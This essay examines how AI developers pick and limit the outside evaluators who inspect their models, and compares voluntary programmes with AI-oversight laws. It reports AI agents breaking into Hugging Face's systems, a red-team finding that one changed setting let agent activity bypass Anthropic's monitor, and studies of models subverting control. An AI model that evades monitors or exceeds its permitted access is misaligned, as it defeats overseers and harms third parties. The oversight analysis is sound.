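OpenAI named its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which studies whether AI models deceive their developers) and Goodfire (a company that analyses the internal workings of models). OpenAI said they would receive some of the resources its own researchers use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models saved during training among these resources. Each assessor gets this access only for an agreed subject.

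Transluce's terms are the most fully public. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December 2026, reviewing some of the company's tests for problems such as deception. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publicly report its requests and any OpenAI refused. OpenAI also had to approve each team member and could screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is close to a clearance decision. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs.

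Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This seems the most important limit, because outsiders cannot test unreleased models themselves. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will see those results.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its main question as whether models try to subvert the methods developers use to align or control them. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and it selects which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else at the company approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation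 becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Apollo has also explained that it can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The rule is sensible because an employee can be wrong about a project they know only slightly, but it also gives OpenAI advance notice of what its staff have been saying. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

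METR has a narrower role at OpenAI than at Anthropic. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed in October, when METR said evaluators should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, had only preliminary agreement in November.

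Goodfire's position is the least clear. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models, though it also plans to publish some results. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI may well benefit from Goodfire's help, but these terms make it hard to call Goodfire an overseer.

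Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors can ask to meet employees who are not on the approved list.

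Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI admitted these groups voluntarily and, he thinks, chose good ones, but he concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. He seems right, since Transluce itself has written that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI presented the programme as supporting its promises under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that the companies signed in September, and the programme may meet that weaker standard.

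### The terms compared

The table gives the answers for each arrangement. "Undisclosed" means that the answer does not appear in the announcements and press coverage cited above. The evaluator may still have had the right, or may have explained the terms elsewhere.

| Arrangement | Who chose the evaluator? | Who set the scope? | What did the developer withhold? | Who could take records away? | Who approved publication? | Who could end access? |
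|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, pre-release tests | Britain created it; developers decide whether to admit it | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | The developer could stop taking part |
| METR, reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic | Anthropic wrote the reports; other terms undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
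| METR, four-company pilot | METR ran it; each company agreed to join | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | METR, after sending a draft as notice | Each company could leave quietly |
| METR, research speed at Anthropic | Anthropic | Undisclosed | Internal codenames; the rest undisclosed | Undisclosed | METR, after redactions by Anthropic | Undisclosed |
| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face incident | OpenAI admitted them; selection undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | OpenAI controlled return visits |
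| METR and Redwood, monitoring review | OpenAI admitted them; selection undisclosed | Undisclosed | Access to some technical staff only | Devices stayed on site; other records undisclosed | Summary only, which OpenAI could redact | Undisclosed |
| METR, embedded at Anthropic | Anthropic | Undisclosed | Customer data, privileged information, model architecture | Undisclosed; METR uses Anthropic's hardware | METR, after narrow redactions | Undisclosed |
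| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | One chapter of a report; who chose it undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Anthropic | Undisclosed |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Agreed with OpenAI | Unapproved staff; material withheld for security, property or technical reasons | Undisclosed | Apollo, after redactions and confirmation of staff remarks | Undisclosed; planned for four months |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves its staff | Agreed; OpenAI rules on requests for more | Models and tests outside the agreed selection | Undisclosed; OpenAI supplies devices | Transluce, after redactions; nothing on internal-only models | Undisclosed; planned for six weeks |
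| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | One training run; METR sets priorities within it | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The developers have some reason to be cautious about records. They fear that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival, and an evaluator that works with several companies is an obvious target for thieves. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models earlier in 2026 and later probed its infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

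METR also keeps its own access lists. METR (2026) explained in February that it has six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. METR chose this system itself, though it presumably helps persuade developers to give its staff access. It also prevents most people at METR from checking a colleague's judgement about an unreleased model.

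Evaluators' largest gains have been in what they can publish. In August, METR and Redwood could not independently tell readers what OpenAI had removed from their summary of the monitoring review. By November, METR could openly dispute Anthropic's redactions, and Apollo and Transluce had secured the right to explain how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions.

The right to end access is much less clear. Most of these projects are short, so a developer that no longer wanted an evaluator might never need to dismiss it and could decline to arrange another project. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment, with broader and deeper access, in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

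## What follows when the overseen body chooses its overseers?

An AI developer that chooses which evaluators to admit has much the same power as the White House had over the access list for the President's Surveillance Program. That power can weaken oversight in five ways. The body under review can pick friendly or less expert readers, keep them from consulting anyone else, admit them too late, or leave them afraid of losing their access. It can also claim the approval of people who could not evaluate the work. (A reader here is any overseer who gets to see the secret material.)

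The government cases give good evidence of isolated readers, late access and claimed approval. They are less clear about friendly readers, and nobody appears to have measured how much the fear of losing access changes what overseers do. For AI developers, there is some direct evidence of late access, but the other four effects are mostly inferred from developers' incentives and the terms they set.

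### How each effect works

John Yoo was at first the only lawyer in his office with access to the surveillance programme, and he made serious errors. Nobody has established why the White House chose him. It may have wanted a friendly lawyer, but it later chose Patrick Philbin, who objected. The 2006 ethics inquiry is a clearer example of selective access, because President Bush refused to give the investigators access while a team looking for the leaker got it.

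A developer can also influence findings by choosing when to invite an evaluator. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that a developer may be more willing to commission a one-off review when it expects good findings. An honest, expert evaluator could then still give the public too favorable a picture, because nobody reviewed the projects that worried the company. This is an inference about incentives, and METR's public criticism of Anthropic is some evidence against assuming that chosen evaluators will be friendly. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats when and why evaluators can be swayed as an open research question.

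Senator Rockefeller is the best example of a reader who could not consult anyone, since the executive's restrictions kept him from taking his doubts to a lawyer or an engineer. Congress also isolates its own members, because the House still bars their personal aides from SCI. AI evaluators are usually better placed because they tend to work in teams and understand the technology, but they may still need a specialist or a colleague whom the developer has not admitted. Charnock and colleagues suggest protecting trade secrets with confidentiality agreements, limits on taking copies off site, and having lawyers review evaluators' notes or a third party hold them. They also warn that a developer with too much control over notes and records could undermine the evaluator's independence. There appears to be no published case of an AI evaluator missing a flaw because it could not ask for help.

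Terrorism prosecutors got access to the surveillance programme only in mid-2004, more than two years after it began. Late access has also limited AI evaluators. METR and Redwood Research began studying OpenAI's agents only after the agents had broken into Hugging Face. The evaluators could not query the model involved and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data.

An earlier visit to Anthropic suggests that evaluators can find vulnerabilities before anything goes wrong. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, he found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, including one in which changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity so that it bypassed the monitor. The evaluators who arrived at OpenAI after the break-in came too late to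 prevent it, though an earlier visit might not have found the weakness that its agents exploited.

Fear of losing access is plausible in both settings but hard to prove. The revocations of August 2025 gave other congressional aides a reason to worry, but any effect on their work is unknown. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) summarises research finding that people who probe AI models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators may soften their findings if they depend on the developer for future work or become close to its staff. METR, however, criticised Anthropic's risk report in May 2026 and got far deeper access in October. But METR is well known and takes no payment for such work. A small evaluator that relied on one developer's fees might reasonably be more cautious.

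The surveillance programme also shows how an agency can claim approval from people who could not evaluate its work. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, took the silence of the lawmakers he briefed as acceptance. An AI developer could do something similar by announcing that outsiders had reviewed a model without explaining how little they saw. There is no clear public case of a developer doing this. It would be easiest where the evaluator can confirm only that a review took place. Of the kinds of disclosure that Charnock and colleagues consider, only saying nothing is less informative. Evaluators who can publish their reasoning and explain what they could not examine are much harder to misrepresent.

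### A worked example

Suppose a developer's restricted project contains one serious flaw. Someone outside the company could choose two readers, each with a 30% chance of spotting it, or the developer could choose five, each with a 10% chance. These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation at first treats the readers as independent, meaning that if one misses the flaw, the next reader's chance of finding it doesn't change.

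Each of the two outside choices misses the flaw 70% of the time, so both miss it 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and at least one finds it 51% of the time. All five of the developer's readers miss it about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so at least one finds it about 41% of the time.

The larger group is also more likely to leak. If each reader has an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 4.9% with five readers and 2.0% with two. The developer would need seven readers to overtake the outside pair's chance of finding the flaw, which would raise its leak risk to 6.8%.

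The comparison depends heavily on how expert the readers are. If each of the developer's five readers had a 20% chance of spotting the flaw, the group would find it 67% of the time and easily beat the outside pair. The two groups do equally well when each of the developer's readers has a chance of about 13%, not much higher than the original 10%.

A developer might well choose better readers than an outsider would. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that excluding every expert with ties to the companies could leave too few qualified auditors. If the outsider could find only readers who each had a 20% chance of finding the flaw, two of them together would find it 36% of the time, less often than the developer's original five.

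Shared blind spots have the opposite effect. Suppose the developer's readers all trained in the same methods, and those methods cannot detect half of all serious flaws. Each reader has no chance of finding a flaw in that half and a 20% chance of finding any given flaw in the other half, so each still finds 10% of flaws on average. But the group's chance of finding a serious flaw falls from 41% to 34%, and adding more readers with the same training could never raise it above 50%.

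Replacing one of those five with an outside reader who does not share the blind spot and has a 30% chance of finding any flaw raises the group's chance to 51%. The leak risk stays the same because the group is no larger.

| Group | Chance of finding the flaw | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers chosen by others, 30% each | 51% | 2.0% |
| Five chosen by the developer, 10% each | 41% | 4.9% |
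| Five more expert readers chosen by the developer, 20% each | 67% | 4.9% |
| Five chosen by the developer who share a blind spot | 34% | 4.9% |
| Four of those five and one outside reader | 51% | 4.9% |

Outside readers can share blind spots too. If the original pair had trained together and both missed the same half of all flaws, but each had a 60% chance of catching any other flaw, they would find the flaw 42% of the time instead of 51%. Having someone else choose the readers helps only if that person chooses experts who differ enough from each other.

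Readers who find a flaw may also keep quiet about it to protect their access. If a quarter of the developer's readers who spotted the flaw did so, the original group's chance of exposing it would fall from 41% to 32%.

The risk of leaks is mainly a reason to admit few readers, and it does not settle who should choose them. A developer's claim to know whom it can trust would matter if the readers it chose were much less likely to leak. Five of them would be as safe as the outside pair only if each had a leak risk of about 0.4%.

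### When few people know what a company has built

All this assumes that someone outside the company knows there is a project to review. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), an Apollo Research report, argues that AI companies may increasingly keep their best systems for internal use. A company could use such a system to do the work of AI researchers, its scarcest and most expensive staff, and use the resulting progress to build a better one. If the first company to build a very powerful system stands to win most of the market, selling access early might only help rivals catch up.

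The same report suggests that companies have weaker reasons to make an internal system safe than a public one. A public product that misbehaves damages a company's reputation and drives away customers, but outsiders may never hear about an internal failure. Safeguards can also make a system less capable, so staff may prefer to work without them. The report focuses on the dangers that an AI system secretly pursuing its own goals could corrupt the research it was helping with, or that a small group could gain a great deal of power before anyone else noticed.

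Stix and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on what companies do internally is limited. They mention that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and that an Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out. These delays could reflect the time needed to test a product. There is now better evidence that companies use some models internally before releasing them, or without planning to release them. METR studied several of Anthropic's unreleased models in autumn 2026, and Transluce's agreement with OpenAI covers at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. But these models were not wholly secret, since the companies let outsiders examine them.

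Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* why an internal system is harder to oversee than a released one. When a company releases a model, customers complain, researchers test it and journalists write about it, regardless of what the company discloses. An internal system produces none of these signals. Regulators then need information to begin oversight but can get it only through oversight. An outside evaluator can have a similar difficulty, because it is hard to request access to a project they have never heard of.

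More disclosure would help with this. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies reveal roughly how many employees can use their internal models, how senior those employees are, and whether access is tiered. Outsiders could then at least tell how concentrated the knowledge was. The paper cites Apollo's report and *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson and colleagues, 2025), written for the research group Forethought, for the concern that insiders could misuse very capable systems or accumulate power without outside oversight.

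They accept that disclosure has drawbacks, since news that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal research could push its competitors to speed up. They therefore propose publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. This is sensible, but a developer that also decided whom to trust could still choose friendly or inexpert readers.

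AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* makes the strongest argument for admitting many more people. AGI here means an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. The essay predicts that only a few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether such a system was trustworthy, and that a similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously. The leaders would invite few outside experts because each one would add to the risk of a leak.

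With a few dozen readers, the small number is a less serious worry than the possibility that they might all have learned from the same colleagues, relied on the same tests and wanted the same project to succeed. In the worked example, 30 independent readers, each with a 10% chance of finding the flaw, would together find it 96% of the time. If they shared the blind spot, their chance would be only 50%.

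The essay suggests giving at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models a company uses internally. If each researcher had a 1% chance of leaking, a leak would be virtually certain, so the proposal works only if the researchers cannot learn anything very dangerous. AI Futures Project tries to ensure this by letting researchers test the models without giving them the files needed to make copies. It also argues that secrecy often fails against the adversaries who matter most. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

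The comparison challenges the defense of secrecy as protection from foreign spies, but it applies less well to commercial secrecy. Rival American companies probably spy on each other less effectively than the Soviet Union did, so keeping research methods from them might slow them down. The essay's author used to oppose openness because it would intensify the race between developers, but came to think they would race about as hard anyway.

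Others doubt that a company could get very far ahead in secret. A commenter on *speculating on secret intelligence explosions 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought a sudden jump in capability unlikely and expected a lot of competition. The comment is informal, but the objection is reasonable. If several companies make similar progress at once, one company's public models give outsiders a rough idea of what the others can build. Outsiders would learn much less from those models about whether a particular company's safeguards worked.

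### The case for letting the developer choose

A developer knows the threats to its systems better than anyone else. Its staff can distinguish a document that would help a thief copy a model from one that would only embarrass a manager. An outsider choosing who may read its documents might not realise how sensitive a project was, or might choose someone who worked closely with a competitor.

This knowledge gives the developer a good claim to set security conditions but a weaker claim to choose the readers, because a developer that knows which assets need protection may not know where the flaws are. Anthropic reviews the simulated tasks on which it trains its models, partly to catch any that might encourage a model to seek power. But the paper on embedded assessments by Charnock and colleagues reports Anthropic's admission that some problematic tasks got through and that it has not measured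 how well its checks work. Its staff had also missed the faults in the monitoring system that METR found in three weeks. The outside review mattered, but so did the developer's help, since METR could not easily have found the faults without detailed knowledge of that system.

The developer also bears much of the loss if a reader steals or leaks its secrets. Evaluators inside a company's offices may overhear conversations or see documents unrelated to their review, and any of this could be valuable to a rival. The public also benefits from preventing theft, since a stolen model could end up with criminals or a hostile government.

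The company can reduce this risk without picking every reader. It can require evaluators to use its own computers, record what they open, and bar them from joining a competitor for a period. According to the same paper, evaluators under strict enough rules could in some respects pose less risk than employees, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

A company may also worry too much about leaks if it suffers the harm from a leak while other people suffer part of the harm from a flaw. In the worked example, adding a second outside reader raises the chance of finding the flaw by 21 percentage points and the chance of a leak by about one point. If the flaw certainly exists, the second reader is worth admitting unless a leak would do more than about 21 times as much harm as the flaw. But a developer that would suffer all the harm from the leak and only a tenth of the harm from the flaw would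 refuse the reader once a leak was about twice as harmful as the flaw.

Developers bear some of the harm from their own mistakes. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". But the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face had no say in who checked OpenAI's safeguards beforehand.

Letting a developer choose its evaluators is also faster, because it can admit one it already trusts without waiting for an outside body to appoint one. OpenAI had METR and Redwood on site within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. In an emergency, getting a good evaluator quickly may be more useful than waiting another month for a better one.

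But an agency that can act quickly can also choose to delay. Tulsi Gabbard's office, for instance, left a whistleblower's request for directions on how to contact Congress unanswered for months. An evaluator already working inside a company can start faster than one invited after an incident, because the evaluator already inside has an agreement in place and knows the systems. Speed is therefore a good reason to arrange access in advance, whoever chooses the evaluator.

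The most persuasive argument for letting developers choose their evaluators is that most of this access is voluntary, and a developer that could not choose might admit none. Charnock and colleagues warn that voluntary reviews can expose well-intentioned companies to bad publicity and legal trouble while shielding companies that refuse to take part. For now, an evaluator picked by Anthropic or OpenAI is much better than none, as evidenced by METR's findings in March 2026. This justifies accepting the developer's choice while nothing better is available, but it does not make the developer a good judge of who should check its work.

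An AI developer's position differs from a government agency's. Congress creates and funds agencies and has a constitutional role in checking them, whereas a developer owns its systems, and its outside evaluators mostly have only the rights it agrees to give them. A developer also has competitors who could profit from its secrets. But it cannot classify information or revoke a government clearance, and it needs customers and investors to trust it. An evaluator that finds a developer's terms unacceptable can refuse to take part and say so publicly, while a member of Congress who walks out of a secret briefing usually cannot tell voters what it was about.

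## Which rules take that choice away from the overseen body?

Most outside access to AI developers' restricted projects is voluntary, so an evaluator who wants to see more has to persuade the company. A law could have someone other than the developer choose the evaluator, entitle that evaluator to see particular material, and penalize refusal. Of the rules compared below, only the European Union's AI Act does all three, and it may not cover models a company uses only internally. Illinois will require audits from 2028 but lets each developer hire its own auditor. California, New York and the White House accord of September 2026 leave developers even more freedom.

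Congress has tried to take similar decisions away from the executive. It partly succeeded in 2008 and mostly failed a year later.

### The House proposal of 2009

In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee tried to end the President's power to limit briefings on a covert action to the Gang of Eight. Its version of that year's intelligence bill would have required the President to brief every member of both intelligence committees. Only the committees could have made exceptions, by determining under their own written procedures that some of their members did not need access.

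The Congressional Research Service describes a weaker amendment that the committee rejected. It would have let the chair and the senior minority member decide together whether to accept a President's request to limit access. If they disagreed, the limit would have taken effect, so a President would have needed the support of only one of them to keep everyone else out.

The committee's minority objected that the bill did not require decisions to be bipartisan and included no way to settle a dispute between Congress and the President. The first objection was fair, because a majority from the President's own party could have used its new power to exclude the members most likely to criticise him.

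On 8 July 2009 the White House said the President's senior advisers would recommend a veto, because the change would restrict "an important established means" of protecting the most sensitive intelligence activities. The Senate committee's bill kept the Gang of Eight, and the House eventually accepted the Senate's proposals, according to the Congressional Research Service. The resulting law required the President to give written reasons for each restriction and review it every 180 days, but he still decided whether to impose it. Both committees kept the procedure unchanged in the following year's bill.

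Congress cannot easily take this power from a President by ordinary legislation, because he can veto the bill and overriding him requires two-thirds of both chambers. Even if the House version had become law, the executive would still have held the information, and a committee cannot decide which members should hear about an operation that the executive has not reported to it.

The House bill also contained smaller changes that would have been useful on their own. One would have required the executive to give the committees material on the legal issues behind a covert action, including the views of government lawyers who disagreed. Another would have let a member send an objection to the Director of National Intelligence, who would have had 48 hours to tell the President. Senator Rockefeller apparently never got an answer to his 2003 letter. The second change would not have guaranteed him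 one, but it would have put his objection before the President.

### The 2008 order to the inspectors general

In 2006 President Bush refused to let the Justice Department's ethics office see the surveillance programme, but on 10 July 2008 he signed the FISA Amendments Act, which ordered inspectors general to investigate it. The act also gave the government new surveillance powers and gave immunity from lawsuits to the companies that had helped it. Bush wanted those parts, which probably explains why he accepted the review. The 2009 proposal offered the White House nothing comparable in exchange for the power it would lose.

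Congress left the executive little room to narrow the order. The Act defined the programme as the intelligence activity involving communications that the President had authorised between 11 September 2001 and 17 January 2007, including the part he had publicly acknowledged, so officials could not comply by opening only that part. The Act also required the review to examine, among other things, access to the programme's legal reviews, dealings with private companies, and relations with the surveillance court. The full results went to four congressional committees.

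The Inspectors General of the DOJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI reported exactly a year after the law took effect. They interviewed about 200 people and read thousands of documents, including senior officials' notes from the time. But five former officials declined to be interviewed or did not respond, including John Yoo, Andrew Card and the former CIA director George Tenet.

The order gave access to the files but could not compel former officials to explain them. Inspectors general can generally subpoena documents, but most cannot compel testimony from people who have left the government. Congress did not add the power to do so to the Act. An evaluator at an AI company could have the same difficulty if the engineer who understood a project had resigned, because a right to see company records does not require a former employee to answer questions.

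The review also had limits that better access would not have fixed. Congress ordered it 18 months after the programme had ended, so it could correct the record but not stop the programme. Congress chose which offices would do the work, but all five belonged to the executive branch.

### Who selects, who sets access, and what happens on refusal

The same three questions separate the AI rules fairly sharply.

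| Rule | Who selects the overseer? | Who sets access? | What happens on refusal? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The Commission, within the Act's limits | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Powers apply since 2 August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The Act sets a minimum; the developer sets security conditions | The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation | Signed; audits begin in January 2028 |
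| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an assessment; the state designates qualified organisations | The developer and the evaluator, by agreement | Nothing | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | Whoever commissions the audit | No general right of access | Nothing for the company; the penalties fall on auditors | Signed; register due by January 2029 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody, because it requires no audit | The developer writes the reports | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeats, for breaking the Act's own duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
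| White House accord | The developer | The developer | No legal penalty | Signed on 29 September 2026 |

None of the American rules in the table yet obliged a developer to admit an outside evaluator in December 2026.

### The European Commission's powers

The Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand the technical documents the Act requires developers to keep and any further information it needs to assess their compliance. If that is not enough, or if it wants to investigate a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the interface customers use or by deeper technical means, including source code.

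The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request for access and set a deadline. In the American secrecy system, the person asking for access usually has to show a need to know. The Commission also gives reasons, but the developer does not judge whether they are good enough. A developer that disagrees can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

A rich developer might prefer to pay a fine rather than give experts access to its computers. But the Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. Most large developers would probably rather let in a few experts than lose European customers.

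The Act is weakest on restricted projects. It generally exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market, so a developer could argue that the Act doesn't cover a system used only for its own research. Kwon and Casper's point about internal systems adds to the problem, since the Commission would first have to learn that such a system existed. It is also unclear whether the Commission has used its evaluation power since August.

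### Illinois: an audit by the developer's own choice of auditor

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law firm DLA Piper's guide *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls Illinois the first American state to require outside audits of AI models. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has followed the law's safety requirements, including its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks.

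As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. It also bars the developer from making payment depend on the result and requires the auditor to have relevant expertise. But the developer still picks the auditor, and nothing in the text stops it from hiring a more lenient one the next year. The ban on result-based payment therefore does little for an auditor who worries about losing the contract.

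The auditor must receive all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. METR and the other evaluators now working inside AI companies have no such legal right. The audited plan must cover risks from internal use, so the audit should extend to at least some restricted projects.

The same paragraph lets the developer restrict note taking, copying and the removal of materials, require the auditor to work on the developer's premises, and impose confidentiality. Representative Jane Harman complained about a similar ban on notes in 2006. The executive branch reportedly imposed that ban, whereas the Illinois legislature has given the developer permission in advance. An auditor with a team and several weeks could at least cope better with these restrictions than a legislator at a single briefing.

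The rules are least settled on what happens when a developer refuses to give the auditor documents. The penalties apply to a developer that fails to have an audit performed as the Act requires, and the attorney general could reasonably argue that an audit without the necessary documents does not count. But only the attorney general can sue, and someone would have to tell the attorney general that documents were missing. The Act protects certain employees who report violations to the state, but not auditors. The auditor's report must describe the nature of the information reviewed, which might reveal that something was withheld, but the developer can redact the report before the state sees it.

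DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted audit report. But the Act exempts unredacted reports "in the possession of" the state from public records requests, so legislators apparently thought the state might sometimes obtain one, perhaps in a lawsuit. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

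For a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois would be $1 million, or about 0.003% of revenue, while the European maximum would be $900 million. If the developer thought an audit would reveal something embarrassing, a $1 million fine would not change its mind, though bad publicity might.

### California and New York

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, requires a state agency to develop, by January 2028, the criteria and application process for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The agency must consider the organizations' expertise, conflicts of interest and independence, and develop procedures for suspending or removing them. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety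 Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the bill a landmark and describes the framework as voluntary.

The second description matters more for access. The final text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), specifies that no developer has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. It does offer a modest incentive, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can treat an audit done to the identified standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A developer might therefore want a designated evaluator's audit on file, especially if it expected a good result.

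From 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state before conducting the audits it covers, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Members of the public will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. An auditor may not seek or accept a job with a company while taking part in its audit. An earlier version would have banned such jobs for 12 months afterwards, which would have done more to discourage auditors from being lenient with a future employer.

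New York's RAISE Act does not use outside auditors. Like the laws in California and Illinois, it requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report serious incidents and assessments of catastrophic risk to state officials. The state can ask questions about those reports, but the developer's staff write them. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that New York and Illinois both bar private lawsuits under their laws, so an evaluator whom a developer turned away could not sue under them.

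DLA Piper describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license the organisations that audit large developers. Developers would still choose among the licensed auditors. Licensing would prevent them from hiring an obviously unqualified friend, but they could still look for the most lenient auditor.

### The White House accord

President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring worked, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all this and receive the reports.

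The accord sets up no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company therefore chooses its evaluator and decides what to show. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh, since outside evaluation goes beyond what some developers had promised before. But a company that broke the promise would face only embarrassment.

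The accord could become the basis for a law. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes its acknowledgement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A law that copied the present wording would require an outside evaluation but let the company choose the evaluator, much as Illinois has done.

The federal government has a separate voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, under an executive order of 2 June 2026. It had not published the framework by 9 September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the President to release it. The government may have obtained better access than any private evaluator has, but because the terms were confidential, outsiders could not answer the three questions about the framework or tell what a developer was free to refuse.

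### Assigning the evaluator

A stronger rule would have a public agency keep a list of qualified evaluators and assign one to each developer at random. California's designated organisations could supply the list. The developer could object to an evaluator, for instance one with a stake in a competitor, and the agency would decide whether the objection was valid.

The developer should have to give a reason each time it rejects an evaluator. Suppose there are nine evaluators on the list and the developer expects three of them to be lenient. If it chooses the evaluator, it can pick a lenient one. A random draw gives it a one in three chance of getting one. If it can first reject two evaluators without explanation, it will reject two strict ones, and its chance rises to three in seven, or 43%. With five such rejections its chance would be 75%, and the random draw would do little to keep it from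 getting a lenient evaluator.

Admitting people the developer does not know creates security risks, and thieves can use a public list to choose whom to target. The agency could reduce these risks by vetting evaluators in advance and requiring them to use the developer's own computers.

Companies could still defeat the rule by influencing who gets on the list. Under SB 813, the working groups that help develop the criteria must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Including those engineers is sensible because they know things the state does not. But if the criteria required years of work inside a leading developer, the list might shrink to people the companies already trusted. Excluding everyone with industry ties would be the opposite mistake, as *Frontier AI Auditing* warned.

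### Bringing help and keeping notes

An overseer should also be able to bring a technical adviser and a lawyer, though this adds two people who might leak. If each person has the 1% leak risk assumed in the earlier worked example, adding them to a lone overseer raises the total risk from 1% to about 3%.

An agency or company could accept the right in principle and then take months to vet the advisers. Vetting them before anyone needs them would avoid that delay, and the Senate Intelligence Committee's designees show that this can work. Before House members could do the same, the House would have to lift its ban on access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) for personal aides.

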